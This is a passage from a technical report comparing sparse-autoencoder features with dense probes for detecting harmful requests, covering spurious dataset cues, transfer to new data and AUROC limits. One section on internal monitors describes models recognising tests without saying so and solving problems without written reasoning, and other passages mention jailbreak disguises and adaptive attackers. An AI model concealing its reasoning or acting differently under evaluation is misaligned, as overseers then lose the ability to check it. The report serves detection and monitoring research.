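If this explanation is right, the features and the residual both contain the information needed to classify the prompt. A high score for a feature-based classifier is then weak evidence that the SAE has captured the concept well, because a classifier trained on what the SAE missed would score about as high. Newer SAE designs that avoid shrinkage might give a different result.

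### A feature for academic formatting

The penalty left relatively few features in use, so the team could read the prompts that activated the most important ones. One feature had a large negative weight, so its activation pushed the classifier strongly toward labeling a prompt harmless. This feature activated on instructions about formatting an academic text, which have little to do with whether the requested information is dangerous.

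Bricken and colleagues then found that the feature was active in 10–15% of the prompts in each of the first three synthetic datasets, and that a strong majority of those prompts were harmless. The classifier had learned from prompts like those in the first dataset, where the correlation was real.

In a hypothetical example, the feature might be active in 12 of 500 harmful prompts (2.4%) and 108 of 500 harmless ones (21.6%). A detector that used only this cue would have an AUROC of 0.5 + (0.216 − 0.024) / 2, or about 0.60. That would be a poor detector, but as one input among many, the cue could still affect a comparison between methods whose AUROCs differ by a few hundredths.

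The team next set the feature to zero everywhere and retrained the classifier. Its scores fell on the first three synthetic datasets, but not on the fourth and fifth, and the score on the human dataset stayed about the same. A researcher who looked only at the first three would have concluded that the feature was useful and put it back. The team also showed that the cue could mislead both the feature-based detector and the dense probe, so the dense probe had evidently learned something similar.

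The formatting cue also makes the result on translated prompts harder to interpret. The score on that dataset fell when the team removed the formatting feature, so formatting probably accounted for part of the score. If the dense probe stopped detecting the cue after translation and the SAE features still detected it, the gap between 0.96 and 0.90 partly reflects the SAE features' continued reliance on formatting.

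Formatting can't explain all the results. Max-pooled features also did well on the fourth and fifth synthetic datasets, where removing the formatting feature didn't lower performance. Removing it also didn't raise the score on the human prompts, as it should have if formatting had been causing many errors there. The team believes the synthetic data contain several spurious correlations, so others may account for the difference.

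Finding this cue is a better argument for SAEs than any of the scores. It fits Nanda and colleagues' view that SAEs are good at finding things nobody thought to look for. Bricken and colleagues consider features particularly well suited to finding spurious correlations in labelled text. They expect individual neurons to be the next best option, though harder to interpret, and say that methods based on counting words miss more abstract patterns. These are judgments rather than test results, and a word count might have exposed this cue, since formatting instructions tend to use a recognisable vocabulary.

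A team could therefore use an SAE to check its proxy task and still deploy a dense probe. It would train a sparse classifier on the features, read the prompts that activate the features with the largest weights, and fix the dataset before comparing detectors. Bricken and colleagues say that full activations may be preferable when performance matters more than the specific benefits of features.

### Why agreement among the synthetic datasets is weak evidence

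Five datasets built in similar ways can share a flaw, in which case their agreement adds little to the result from one of them. Suppose a researcher initially thinks SAE features are equally likely to be better or worse than a dense probe on real prompts. If the features are better, they will outperform the probe on every synthetic dataset. If they are worse, they will outperform it on a dataset only if that dataset has a flaw that favours them, which has a 30% probability.

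If features win on one dataset, the probability that they really are better is 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.3), or 77%. If the researcher builds five datasets independently and features win on all of them, the probability rises to 99.8%, because five separate flaws would be very unlikely. But if all five come from the same procedure and either all or none have the flaw, the probability remains 77%.

The datasets in this study are partly independent. The third is a translation of the second, so the two are far from independent. Relying on the formatting cue apparently didn't help on the fourth and fifth, which makes them more informative, but they may share other features of synthetic text.

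The human dataset isn't decisive either, because there is only one, the dense probe's lead on it was slight, and people who write test prompts may phrase them differently from people who want a weapon. It still deserves extra weight because it is less likely to share the synthetic datasets' flaws. For a team with a limited budget, a second dataset from a different source would probably be worth more than several more synthetic ones.

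Anthropic continued to rely on synthetic data in later work. Its researchers had no labelled examples for comparing classifiers of harmful documents, so they generated some with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The harmless documents were answers to chemistry and biology questions from a public benchmark, and the harmful ones came from a version of the model trained only to be helpful. The two sets may therefore differ in style as well as harmfulness, and a classifier could score well by recognising the style.

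A similar doubt applies to a classifier for questions about nuclear weapons. Anthropic trained and tested it on synthetic prompts based on warning signs from the US National Nuclear Security Administration, as Axios reported in *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025). It caught 94.8% of the harmful queries and raised no false alarms. The absence of false alarms is impressive only if the harmless prompts included some that closely resembled harmful ones. Testing on real messages, as Rakuten did with its filter for personal information, shows more directly how a detector trained on synthetic text performs.

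### Internal monitors in December 2026

Anthropic now also detects misuse by asking Claude to assess the safety of its own conversations. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia et al., 2026) describes a system that gives Claude a short instruction to do this after each reply. At a false alarm rate of 1%, Claude flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier had labeled potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones. These figures measure agreement with another classifier, so they exclude violations that neither detected. In use, however, the method has revealed large-scale misuse that Anthropic's other methods had missed.

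Anthropic's interpretability team has meanwhile become more interested in monitoring the model's own reasoning. On 3 December 2026, Jack Lindsey published *Interpretability team priorities update*, which describes a shift from trying to fully explain neural networks towards research that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. People who read only a model's text may therefore miss more of what it is doing, so monitors that read activations are more urgent.

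In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train one copy of a language model to describe an activation in words and another to rebuild the activation from that description. Before the release of Claude Opus 4.6, they used this method to find cases in which the model's activations represented the situation as a test but its output didn't mention this.

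Such beliefs are harder to label than bioweapons questions because a reader can't check them against the text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore compared their findings with those of other methods. They also tested the tool on a model that researchers had deliberately misaligned, which is another proxy. Lindsey says investigations of unwanted behaviour, such as cyberattacks on real systems, often depend on similar questions about what a model was "thinking" when it acted.

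## Google DeepMind's test on harmful requests

In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team published informal research notes titled *Negative Results for Sparse Autoencoders on Downstream Tasks and Deprioritising SAE Research*. The team had put much of its effort into SAEs, and Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues wanted to know whether that work was useful. They compared SAE probes with an ordinary dense probe on a proxy task, detecting harmful intent in requests to a chatbot. The dense probe was almost perfect, even on new kinds of text, where the team had expected SAE features to have the advantage.

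### Why the team chose harmful intent

Smith and colleagues reasoned that if SAEs will one day help with ambitious goals, such as finding out whether a model only pretends to share its developers' aims, they should already make something new possible today. They wanted a task that had an objective score, mattered to other people, and might let SAEs outperform other methods. They chose detecting harmful requests because it has an obvious use and labelled examples are easy to find. Even if SAEs failed at the task, it could still be used to test later SAEs.

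The team hoped that sparse SAE probes, which it expected to rely less on spurious correlations, would transfer to new data better than dense probes. With enough data, any probe can ignore patterns peculiar to its training examples, so its performance on new kinds of text depends on how far it has learned the concept itself rather than spurious correlations.

This prediction assumed that harmful intent is a fairly simple combination of concepts such as danger and violence, and that an SAE has a feature or a small group of features for each concept.

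### The training data and the new data

A request counted as harmful if the user was asking for something harmful, whether or not the model would refuse. For training, the team took harmful requests from the public HarmBench collection and harmless ones from Alpaca, a public set of general-purpose instructions. It disguised some of the harmful requests with jailbreaks, most of which ask the model to play a role. It also created harmless look-alikes by putting a harmful request inside an innocent task, such as counting the request's words. Checking for dangerous words can't solve this task, because a look-alike contains the same words as the original request.

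The OOD set differed from the training data in all of these respects:

| | Training and validation | OOD set |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | HarmBench | AdvBench, another public collection |
| Harmless requests | Alpaca | Internal chat data; prompts that sound toxic but aren't |
| Disguises | Four jailbreaks | Two other jailbreaks |
| Look-alikes | Counting the words of a request; ignoring one request in a list | Finding synonyms for its key words; repeating it in capitals |
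| Examples | 4,046 and 1,014 | 3,850 |

Where the team had jailbreaks of different strengths, it put the weaker ones in the training set to make the transfer harder.

The probes read layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B IT, the chat version of an open Google model. Max pooling worked best, but reading the token that closes the user's turn did about as well. Smith and colleagues suspect that the model gathers information about the whole request at that token. This would explain why pooling helped less here than on Anthropic's synthetic bioweapons prompts.

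The team first used SAEs from Gemma Scope, its own public collection. These were trained on general text rather than the model's chats, so they might have lacked features for chat. To make the comparison fairer, the team used chats to train new SAEs and to fine-tune the original ones. Both approaches helped about equally, and the team reports results for the fine-tuned SAEs. Adding the probes' training prompts to the fine-tuning data made no significant difference.

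### What the SAE lost on new text

The dense probe had an AUROC of 1.0 on the training and validation sets and 0.999 on the OOD set. Single SAE features were much weaker and did not fit even the training data well, although the best feature from the fine-tuned SAEs came close to the dense probe in some cases. Probes with 5 to 20 features were nearly perfect on the training and validation sets but clearly worse on the OOD set. Fine-tuning the SAEs on chats closed only about half the gap to the dense probe.

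The prediction was wrong about transfer to new data, which mattered most to the team. The sparse probes fitted the original data well but transferred worse than the dense probe, which lost almost no performance.

One possible reason is that a few features are too few. To check whether the SAE itself was losing something, the team trained linear probes on its reconstruction x̂ in place of the activation x. Such a probe can use every feature at once, as the decoder's formula shows:

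w·x̂ = w·(Dz + c) = (Dᵀw)·z + w·c

The right-hand side is a weighted sum of all the features plus a constant. If this probe still does worse than one on x, a limit on the number of features can't be the reason. Compared with the dense probe, it lost this much AUROC:

| | Training | Test, same sources | OOD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original SAE | 0.0009 | 0.0018 | 0.048 |
| Fine-tuned SAE | 0.0013 | 0.0024 | 0.039 |

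On new text, the AUROC falls from 0.999 for the dense probe to about 0.951 for the probe on the original SAE's reconstruction. The dense probe ranks a harmless request above a harmful one in about one pair in 1,000, and the probe on the reconstruction does so in about one pair in 20. On test data from the same sources, the drop in AUROC is 27 times smaller. A team that tested only on that data would have concluded that the SAE preserved practically everything relevant.

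Smith and colleagues take the OOD loss as a sign that the SAE discards relevant information. The information may also survive, and the probe may have learned the wrong direction, since many directions separate the training data almost perfectly. Training a probe on reconstructions of some of the OOD texts would help distinguish these explanations. If that probe also underperformed on the remaining OOD texts, the information would probably be missing.

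### The question-mark feature

In an early version of the experiment, one of the features that best separated HarmBench from Alpaca seemed to respond to question marks. The team found that only Alpaca contained questions. All the harmful examples were instructions, so a detector could do well by treating every question as harmless. The datasets also differed in other formatting, such as prompts that ended in brackets. The team removed these differences before running the main comparison.

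This cleaning helped the dense probe too, since it would presumably have learned the same cues and then done worse on new text. Smith and colleagues admit that this biases the comparison against SAEs, because the dense probe benefits from the removal of a fault that they found using the SAE. They doubt that they would have noticed the fault with dense probes alone unless they had read the data, though Kantamneni and colleagues found similar faults with simpler methods. The SAE can come from a different model than the one the final probe will read, because the fault is in the texts. A team with no SAE for its own model could inspect its dataset with one for Gemma.

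Faults of this kind are common in public data on harmful requests. Llorente-Saguer (2026) noticed in *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* that every AdvBench prompt ends in a full stop, while Alpaca prompts typically don't. A classifier using only the final punctuation mark had an AUROC above 0.99. A probe trained on the original files could therefore seem to detect harmful intent almost perfectly when it had learned to detect full stops.

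Harmful and harmless prompts can still differ in phrasing after punctuation is removed. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained probes on pairs of harmful and harmless datasets. The probes were more than 98% accurate on held-out examples from the same pairs, and simple classifiers based on counts of words and short phrases mostly exceeded 95%. The team then had GPT-4o replace the harmful content with something innocent while keeping each sentence's structure, so that a question about making a bomb became one about making bread. The probes still classified between 63% and 92% of these rewritten prompts as harmful. When GPT-4o also rephrased the innocent prompts, the probes in that test recognised at least 83% of them as harmless. The probes had apparently learned how requests in the harmful datasets are phrased.

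Smith and colleagues' look-alikes guard against a probe that relies on dangerous words, but less against one that relies on phrasing. They describe HarmBench as direct instructions, and AdvBench consists of direct instructions too, so a phrasing cue could also work on the OOD set. The toxic-sounding harmless prompts in that set would make such a cue less useful. The score of 0.999 is therefore good evidence that the dense probe does more than detect dangerous words, but somewhat weaker evidence that it has learned to detect harmful intent.

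### Four explanations, applied to a policy

Smith and colleagues suggest four reasons why a probe with a few SAE features transferred worse, and they suspect that several are true at once. Which ones are true matters to a team with a written policy, because they have different remedies.

Harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few concepts, in which case even a perfect SAE would not produce a good sparse probe. HarmBench and Alpaca define the concept only through examples, so the labels may depend on many small judgements by the people who compiled them. Smith and colleagues find it surprising that a linear probe would transfer so well if this were true, but the probe's direction could be a mixture of many concepts. The earlier policy on threats also combines several conditions and exceptions. The more exceptions a policy has, the less likely a few features will be enough, and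 a better SAE won't help. The team could check this by training a separate probe for each part of the policy. If sparse probes match dense ones on parts such as "names a time" and "quotes somebody else" but fail on the whole policy, the difficulty is in combining the parts.

Another possibility is that the concepts are simple but the SAE has learned them badly. A threat feature might activate on ordinary insults and stay inactive on politely worded threats. Testing the feature on near misses and polite threats would reveal this. Fine-tuning the SAE on chats made single features much better detectors, which fits this explanation. A team with this problem should look for a better SAE.

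The SAE may also lack some of the directions, so the probe must approximate them with the features that exist. The loss on the reconstruction is the best evidence for this. The problem is likely to be worse for rare violations than for harmful requests in general, as it was for bioweapons in Anthropic's SAEs. DeepMind's experience with fine-tuning suggests that adding text on the subject may only partly solve it.

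Finally, spurious cues may have features as clear as those for the real concept, as the question-mark feature shows. Ranking features by how much their averages differ between the two classes can put a question-mark feature above one for danger. *When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) reports that such features are common in a study of 18 datasets of attacks and harmless prompts. Fomin trained a classifier on all the datasets, then retrained it with one dataset left out at a time, and counted a feature as a shortcut if its weight fell to half or less in any of these runs. Among the 50 features with the largest weights, 28% were shortcuts on a Llama model and 44% on a Gemma model. The Llama figure ranges from 14% to 56% depending on the cutoff.

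Shortcuts are only part of the problem, so a person could not fix it just by reading the features, deleting the irrelevant ones and retraining the probe. Smith and colleagues had in effect already removed the shortcuts by cleaning the data, and a gap remained. In Fomin's study, deleting the 14 shortcut features changed the AUROC of the Llama probe by only 0.001, because other features made up for them.

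### What a nearly perfect baseline can still tell

The dense probe scored 0.999, which left almost no room for SAE probes to do better but makes their lower score informative. A linear classifier could easily find the signal in the activations, and probes on a few SAE features missed part of it. Had the dense probe scored 0.80, it would be unclear whether the SAE was at fault or the model didn't represent the concept well.

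But this proxy is a poor test of the original prediction, which was that sparse probes would do better where a dense probe goes wrong by relying on spurious correlations. The team had cleaned the data, and the dense probe made very few errors. A reader who commented on the post objected that a linear probe is close to the best possible tool on clean data, and that an SAE probe can learn only a subset of what a linear probe can. Restricting the probe would help only if the restriction excluded cues that fail on new text.

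Fomin's study comes closer to testing that case, because its dense probes do fail. A dense probe on the Llama model had an AUROC of 0.996 on test examples from its training datasets, but 0.912 on datasets left out of training. The SAE probe did worse still on the left-out datasets, with 0.838, although it read a different layer, which makes the comparison less clean. On the larger Gemma model, however, the SAE probe classified 76.2% of examples from unseen datasets correctly and the dense probe only 68.3%. The Gemma result is a reason not to assume that DeepMind's ranking holds in general.

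Smith and colleagues also report only AUROC, and the last few thousandths of an AUROC matter a great deal to moderators. AUROC is the area under the curve that plots recall against the false alarm rate, so a score of 0.999 leaves an area of 0.001 above the curve. Let r be the recall at a false alarm rate of 1%. At lower false alarm rates the recall is at most r, so the area above the curve is at least 0.01 × (1 − r). This gives

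0.01 × (1 − r) ≤ 0.001, so r ≥ 0.9

The dense probe therefore catches at least 90% of the harmful requests in the OOD set when it flags 1% of the harmless ones. The same calculation gives no minimum above zero for the probe on the SAE's reconstruction, which has an AUROC of about 0.951. At a false alarm rate of one in 1,000, which a busy platform might need, even an AUROC of 0.999 gives no minimum above zero.

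Real detectors differ this much. Llorente-Saguer compared two ways of finding a harmful direction, which had average AUROCs of 0.982 and 0.975. At a false alarm rate of 1%, they caught 80% and 71% of harmful prompts. ShieldGemma, a nine-billion-parameter safety classifier from Google, had an AUROC of 0.94 on the same data and caught only 30%.

AUROC also doesn't measure how well a particular threshold works. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) reports that a threshold chosen on one dataset doesn't carry over to another, and that probes flagged 29% to 42% of harmless prompts that sound harmful. This may partly explain why Wang and colleagues found such poor transfer. Their probes, trained on other harmful datasets, caught at most 31% of HarmBench at a fixed threshold. A probe can rank new texts well and still put nearly all of them on the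 wrong side of the threshold. A team that moves a detector from a proxy to real messages should expect to reset the threshold.

### The decision to give SAEs a lower priority

After this project the team stopped prioritising fundamental research on SAEs. This experiment was only part of the reason, though people sometimes attribute the decision to it alone. Smith and colleagues call their probing results "disheartening but not enough to pivot on their own". Other groups had found that SAEs did worse than simpler methods at probing, unlearning and steering a model's behaviour. Most of the successes against fair baselines involved rather contrived tasks or simple concepts, such as whether a text is a regular expression (a formula for searching text). The team argues that if SAEs were a large step forward, good uses for them should not be so hard to find.

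Smith and colleagues are cautious about drawing conclusions from a single task, because SAEs may succeed through a lucky choice of task or fail on one that suits them badly when they would do well on other important tasks. In hindsight, they are also unsure whether even an ideal SAE should beat a dense probe on new kinds of text. They still expect SAEs to be useful for exploring strange behaviour in models and faults in datasets. They advise people who continue with SAEs to study why they fail on practical tasks and to spend less time improving the trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction.

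The post started an argument about what the experiment had tested. Marks, who favours practical tasks as a test of interpretability, thinks this one provides little evidence about SAEs. Even if an SAE had a clean feature for every concept and missed nothing, he wouldn't necessarily expect sparse probes to transfer much better than dense ones. In his view, the experiment tested whether classifiers generalise better when they depend on a few sensible concepts, and the negative result is evidence against interpretability in general for this kind of task. He thinks a fairer test would let people choose which features a probe may use, based on what the features mean.

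Nanda replied to Marks that many results together had changed his own mind. He still counts this one against SAEs, because detecting harmful intent is a task people care about. He would have been content with slightly worse SAE probes, but a large gap suggests to him that the SAE failed to find the right concept, either because the model has no single concept of harmful intent or because the SAE is poor. Both are among the team's four explanations, and the experiment can't show which is right.

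The commenter who thought the test unfair also argued that the model may have its own concept that resembles harmful intent but differs slightly from the labels. An SAE that represented this concept correctly could lose to a dense probe because of that difference. The commenter suggested testing SAEs on predicting the model's behaviour, such as whether it will refuse. That would be a better task for understanding the model, but the objection matters less for a content policy, because moderators have to apply the policy's concept even if the model's differs.

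*Position*, a paper by Peng, Movva and colleagues on the uses of SAEs, distinguishes between acting on known concepts and discovering unknown ones, much as Nanda did in his talk. The harmful-intent project contains an example of each. The SAE was outperformed at detecting the concept the team had specified, but it found the question marks, which nobody had thought to look for.

### Probes in Gemini

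Smith and colleagues were surprised by how well linear probes worked and expected them to be useful for monitoring that uses little compute. Four of them, including Nanda, later worked on Kramár and colleagues' probes for detecting cyberattack requests. That study included no SAE probes, so it can't show whether the proxy ranked SAEs correctly, but it does show how much worse a dense probe can do on the kinds of input a deployed chatbot receives.

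The harmful-intent task varied the sources, the disguises and the look-alikes, but the prompts stayed short. Smith and colleagues had avoided jailbreaks with many tokens because collecting the activations slowed down their work. This was a sensible economy, and it excluded the kind of shift that later caused the most trouble. Kramár and colleagues compared a linear probe that averages over all tokens with two probes that learn how much attention to give each token. One of these takes a single weighted average over the whole prompt. The other computes a weighted average for every run of ten tokens and keeps the highest. They missed the following shares of attacks:

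| | Linear probe | Attention, whole prompt | Attention, runs of ten tokens | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short prompts | 13.7% | 10.0% | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Conversations of several turns | 63.3% | 35.9% | 26.3% | 13.5% |
| Very long prompts | 99.1% | 87.9% | 3.0% | 6.1% |
| Attacks rewritten as part of a story | 47.6% | 43.4% | 42.5% | 20.7% |

The two attention probes perform almost equally well on short prompts. On a group of public datasets whose training and test texts came from the same source, the whole-prompt probe scored slightly higher, with a median AUROC of 0.983 against 0.979. A team that used those datasets as its proxy would have picked the whole-prompt probe, which misses 88% of attacks in very long prompts.

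Training on long prompts also solves this problem. An attention probe trained that way missed only 1.3% of the long attacks, but the training required 22 times the resources. Kramár and colleagues preferred to keep training on short prompts and change how the probe combines tokens. No method did best on every kind of input, and many of the differences between the better probes were too small to be reliable.

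Google DeepMind also combined a probe with a language model. The probe classifies the clear cases, and the language model classifies those with intermediate probe scores. With Gemini 2.5 Flash as the language model, this combination made fewer weighted errors than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost, though the margins of error are wide. For such a system, the probe's ranking of easy cases matters less than whether it gives hard cases intermediate scores, and a proxy task made of easy cases can't measure that.

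Google has since put probes based on this work into Gemini. Kramár and colleagues warn that their methods do little against attackers who keep adapting their requests to the detector. In its earlier task, DeepMind held out two jailbreaks to simulate new ones, but it chose both in advance, so the task couldn't test the probe against attackers who adapt to it.

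## A test on 113 datasets, and why one proxy task is not enough

In Smith and colleagues' experiment, SAE probes lost to a dense probe at detecting harmful requests, but a single task can suit a method unusually well or badly. A month earlier, Kantamneni and colleagues had published a test on 113 datasets. Each involves a yes-or-no question about a text, such as whether it is hate speech, whether a sentence is grammatical or whether a program is written in Python. In *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing*, a post about the project, the two lead authors say they did not want to look only where a result was easy to find, so they included tasks they expected to be hard, such as guessing from a headline whether a newspaper ran the article on its front page.

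### Adding SAE probes to the usual methods

A researcher who needs a classifier can train several kinds and keep the one that does best on held-out validation data. Kantamneni and colleagues asked whether this researcher would get better results with SAE probes among the options. The ordinary options were five methods that read the full activation at the last token: logistic regression, logistic regression on a compressed version of the activation, nearest neighbours, boosted decision trees and small neural networks. For each dataset, the team chose the method with the highest validation AUROC and recorded its AUROC on separate test data. It then added the SAE probes and chose again:

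benefit of SAEs = test AUROC of the choice with SAE probes − test AUROC of the choice without them

The benefit can be negative. Suppose logistic regression scores 0.91 on the validation data and 0.90 on the test data, while an SAE probe scores 0.92 and 0.88. A researcher who has both will choose the SAE probe for its higher validation score and lose 0.02 on the test data. Choosing by test score would overstate the benefit, because with enough SAE probes to pick from, one would beat logistic regression by luck.

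With balanced classes and up to 1,024 training examples, an SAE probe was the choice on 14 of the 113 datasets, and the average test score fell slightly. The team had expected little from this condition, because a dense probe with plenty of data can find the right direction by itself. SAE probes were supposed to help when learning is difficult, so the team made it difficult in four ways:

| Condition | What the team varied |
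|---|---|
| Scarce data | 2 to 1,024 training examples |
| Class imbalance | Positives make up 5% to 95% of the examples |
| Label noise | Up to half of the training labels flipped |
| Shifted data | Eight tasks with altered test texts, for example in another language |

SAE probes gave no meaningful average improvement under any of these conditions. They were chosen on as many as 40 datasets under some conditions, but with very few examples this means little, because many methods had perfect validation scores and the team broke ties in favour of SAEs. Validation data would be a misleading basis for choosing a method under label noise or data shift, so in those cases the team compared one SAE probe directly with logistic regression. The overall result was the same for Llama-3.1-8B as for Gemma-2-9B, although the team did not repeat the shifted-data test on Llama.

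One of the shifted tasks was to detect the phrase "living room". A single SAE feature had an AUROC of 0.99 in English but only 0.64 after the team translated the test texts into French, because the feature was inactive on the French phrase. In an earlier post about the project, lead authors Subhash and Josh attribute failures of this kind to the SAEs' training text, which was mostly English. The team also tried discarding features whose descriptions looked irrelevant. This raised the AUROC on shifted texts by 0.024 for "living room" and 0.052 for another task, far less than the shift had lowered it. A moderation team whose users write in several languages should therefore check a threat feature in each language, even if the feature looks perfect in English.

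Newer SAEs did not clearly help either. The team compared eight designs from October 2023 to December 2024 and found a slight upward trend that was not statistically significant, although the newer designs reconstruct activations better. *SynthSAEBench* (2026), a benchmark of artificial activations whose true features are known, reproduces the gap between SAEs and dense probes. The best SAE design reached an F1 of about 0.88, while dense probes averaged 0.974.

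### A better baseline for pooling

These SAE probes read only the last token, whereas Bricken and colleagues had pooled features over the whole prompt. Kantamneni and colleagues therefore tried max pooling as well, and at first it seemed to rescue the SAE probes:

| SAE probes | Dense methods | Datasets on which SAE probes won |
|---|---|---|
| Last token | Last token | 2.2% |
| Max-pooled | Last token | 19.6% |
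| Last token or max-pooled | Last token or attention-pooled | 8.7% |

The middle comparison is unfair, because only the SAE probes can pool. Max pooling the raw activations doesn't fix this, since the highest value of a single entry means little. Bricken and colleagues had used this baseline, and Kantamneni and colleagues found that it works poorly. They instead trained a probe that learns which tokens to attend to:

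score = Σₜ aₜ (xₜ·v), where aₜ = e^(xₜ·q) / Σₛ e^(xₛ·q)

Here xₜ is the activation at token t. The learned vector q sets the weight of each token, and v is used to score how positive the token looks. Suppose a text has three tokens for which x·q is 0, 0 and 3, and x·v is −1, −1 and 4. The third token gets 91% of the weight, and the text's score is about 3.5. A plain average of the x·v values would be 0.67. This probe can pick out one threatening phrase in a long message without an SAE. When the team included it in the comparison, the SAE probes lost more than half of their wins.

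The paper describes the sample as 60 random datasets, but its detailed results list 46, and the percentages match 1, 9 and 4 wins out of 46. On only four of these datasets does the best SAE probe lead every dense probe by at least 0.007:

| Task | Best SAE probe | Best dense probe |
|---|---|---|
| Is this commonsense statement true? | 0.708 | 0.697 |
| Is this medical text about a digestive disease? | 0.686 | 0.677 |
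| Is this news story about entertainment? | 0.973 | 0.965 |
| Is this question about somebody's beliefs? | 0.994 | 0.987 |

These leads are so small that some may be due to chance. The study's test sets averaged 1,945 texts. If half are positive, an AUROC of 0.9 measured on that many texts has a standard error (the typical size of its chance variation) of about 0.007. Also, none of the four tasks closely resembles a content policy.

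### The mislabelled sentences in CoLA

One of the 113 datasets is CoLA, a well-known collection of English sentences labelled as grammatical or ungrammatical. A single feature from the largest SAE classified these sentences with an AUROC of 0.76 and seemed to respond to ungrammatical text. When the team read the sentences where the feature and the labels disagreed, the labels often looked wrong. For example, CoLA labels "He will can go" and "An example of these substances be tobacco" as grammatical.

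The team then asked three language models to judge 1,000 random sentences. Their majority vote differed from CoLA's labels on 25% of the sentences. When CoLA's creators had five linguistics PhD students check the labels, the students disagreed with 13% of them.

The team then trained three detectors on the original labels: the single feature, an SAE probe with 128 features, and a logistic regression on the full activation. All three agreed with the vote about equally often. But on the sentences where the vote contradicted CoLA, the single feature did best and the logistic regression did worst by a wide margin. Subhash and Josh took this as evidence that a single feature can't overfit to wrong labels.

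That is probably true, but the test exaggerates the advantage. There are only two labels, so on these sentences a detector agrees with the vote exactly when it disagrees with CoLA's label. A detector that had learned CoLA's labels perfectly would score 0%, and a coin toss would score 50%. A detector can therefore score higher on this test by fitting its training labels badly, whatever the reason.

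The vote isn't a reliable standard either. With an earlier prompt, the models accepted sentences that lacked a full stop, so the final prompt required correct punctuation as well as grammar. Some of the 25% may therefore be disagreements about punctuation. One of the sentences that activated the feature most strongly was "Gilgamesh wanted to seduce Ishtar, and seduce Ishtar he did." The models voted against it too, but it is correct English with an unusual word order.

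The team later found that they could discover the bad labels without SAEs. The sentences labelled grammatical that logistic regression most confidently classified as ungrammatical included "Rub the cloth on the baby torn." In a dataset of human and ChatGPT writing, an SAE feature for punctuation led the team to notice that the ChatGPT texts more often ended in a full stop, but logistic regression could also reveal this. The team still found the SAE more convenient because others had already published descriptions of its features. They also suspect that their simpler method would miss a cue that was only the second or third most important.

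If a quarter of a proxy task's labels were wrong, a perfect detector would score only 75% accuracy, and a detector that had learned the labellers' habits could score higher. A team with a written policy can look for wrong labels with little effort by listing the texts on which any reasonably good detector most confidently contradicts the label, then having a reviewer check those labels against the policy.

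### A study in which SAE features won

Gallifant, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoder Features for Classifications and Transferability*, reached a much more favourable conclusion. They also used Gemma 2 models and Google's public SAEs, but focused on safety-related tasks such as detecting jailbreaks, harmful prompts and toxic messages in several languages. Their SAE classifiers achieved a macro F1 (the average of the F1 scores for the two classes) above 0.8, and generally beat a dense probe on the last token and a classifier based on word counts.

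Their method sums each feature's values over all the tokens of a text, sets the feature to 1 if the total exceeds 1 and to 0 otherwise, and fits a logistic regression to all the features at once. This discards how strongly each feature was active and makes the result depend on the text's length. A feature with a value of 0.2 on every token counts as absent from a text of four tokens and present in a text of ten. If toxic messages in a dataset tend to be longer than harmless ones, the classifier could benefit from the difference in length.

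The size of the advantage varies a lot within the study. In one experiment on toxic messages, the SAE features scored between 0.85 and 0.90 and the dense probe between 0.80 and 0.85. But the two were almost equal in an appendix on multilingual toxicity, which compares them at three layers of two models, with original and translated messages. The SAE features were ahead in seven of the twelve comparisons, behind in four and level in one, and the difference never exceeded 0.014. Gallifant and colleagues also found that when they trained in one language and tested in another, the full set of SAE features had the best peak scores, while a small selection had a better average.

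Lamsiyah and colleagues argue in their survey that these results need not contradict those on the 113 datasets, because the two teams compared different things:

| | Kantamneni and colleagues | Gallifant and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 113 of many kinds | Mostly related to safety |
| SAE features in the main classifier | 16 or 128 | All |
| Pooling of SAE features | None; maximum in one experiment | Sum, then on or off |
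| Dense probe | Last token; attention-pooled in one experiment | Last token |
| Score | AUROC | Macro F1 |

According to the survey, whether SAE features are pooled does not explain whether they win or lose, since both teams tried pooling. Both also tried turning features into on-or-off values. Kantamneni and colleagues did this after max pooling and found that it made the scores worse. To find the cause, researchers would have to change the pooling, feature selection and classifier one at a time while keeping the model, layer, data, labels and tuning effort the same. The survey, which covers research up to 12 October 2026, lists this as work still to be done.

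For a team building a filter, the practical difference between the two studies is which dense probes they tested. The results from Gallifant and colleagues are a reason to prefer pooled SAE features to a last-token probe. However, they did not test an attention-pooled probe, the baseline that removed most of the SAE probes' advantage in the other study.

### Moderation, wrong answers and film reviews

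Tillman and Mossing (2025), in *Investigating Task-Specific Prompts and Sparse Autoencoders for Activation Monitoring*, tested probes on a version of GPT-4o at OpenAI. Two of their tasks, detecting harassment and detecting violence, are close to real policy enforcement. For these they used 2,610 passages that experts had labelled for OpenAI's moderation categories. The other tasks were judging whether GPT-4o had answered a factual question correctly and whether a film review was positive.

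Max-pooled SAE probes beat last-token dense probes on most of these tasks, but did worse on film reviews when training examples were scarce. The researchers suspect that the model sums up a review's sentiment at the last token, so pooling mainly adds noise from the other tokens. An SAE probe that used only the last token did better than the pooled one, which suggests that the problem was the pooling and not the SAE. Harassment can be a single remark early in a long conversation, and in that case using every token is more helpful. A team that chose its pooling rule on film reviews could easily choose the wrong one for harassment.

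A third method needed the fewest labelled examples. Tillman and Mossing added a question after the passage, such as whether it contains violence, and trained a dense probe on the last token of the combined text. The question probably makes the model gather the relevant information there. This requires extra computation for every passage, but the probes transferred better to new kinds of data. The researchers trained probes on English passages and tested them on other languages, and did the same for conversations and single messages. In two of the four comparisons, the SAE probes transferred worse than an ordinary last-token probe with a similar score on the original kind of data. The probes with the added question did at least as well as the ordinary ones in all four.

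Like Gallifant and colleagues, Tillman and Mossing did not include an attention-pooled probe, so their results can't show whether SAE features are better than raw activations or whether pooling is better than reading one token. They also informally observed that a much smaller model trained specifically for moderation matched or slightly beat their best methods.

### How much several proxies help

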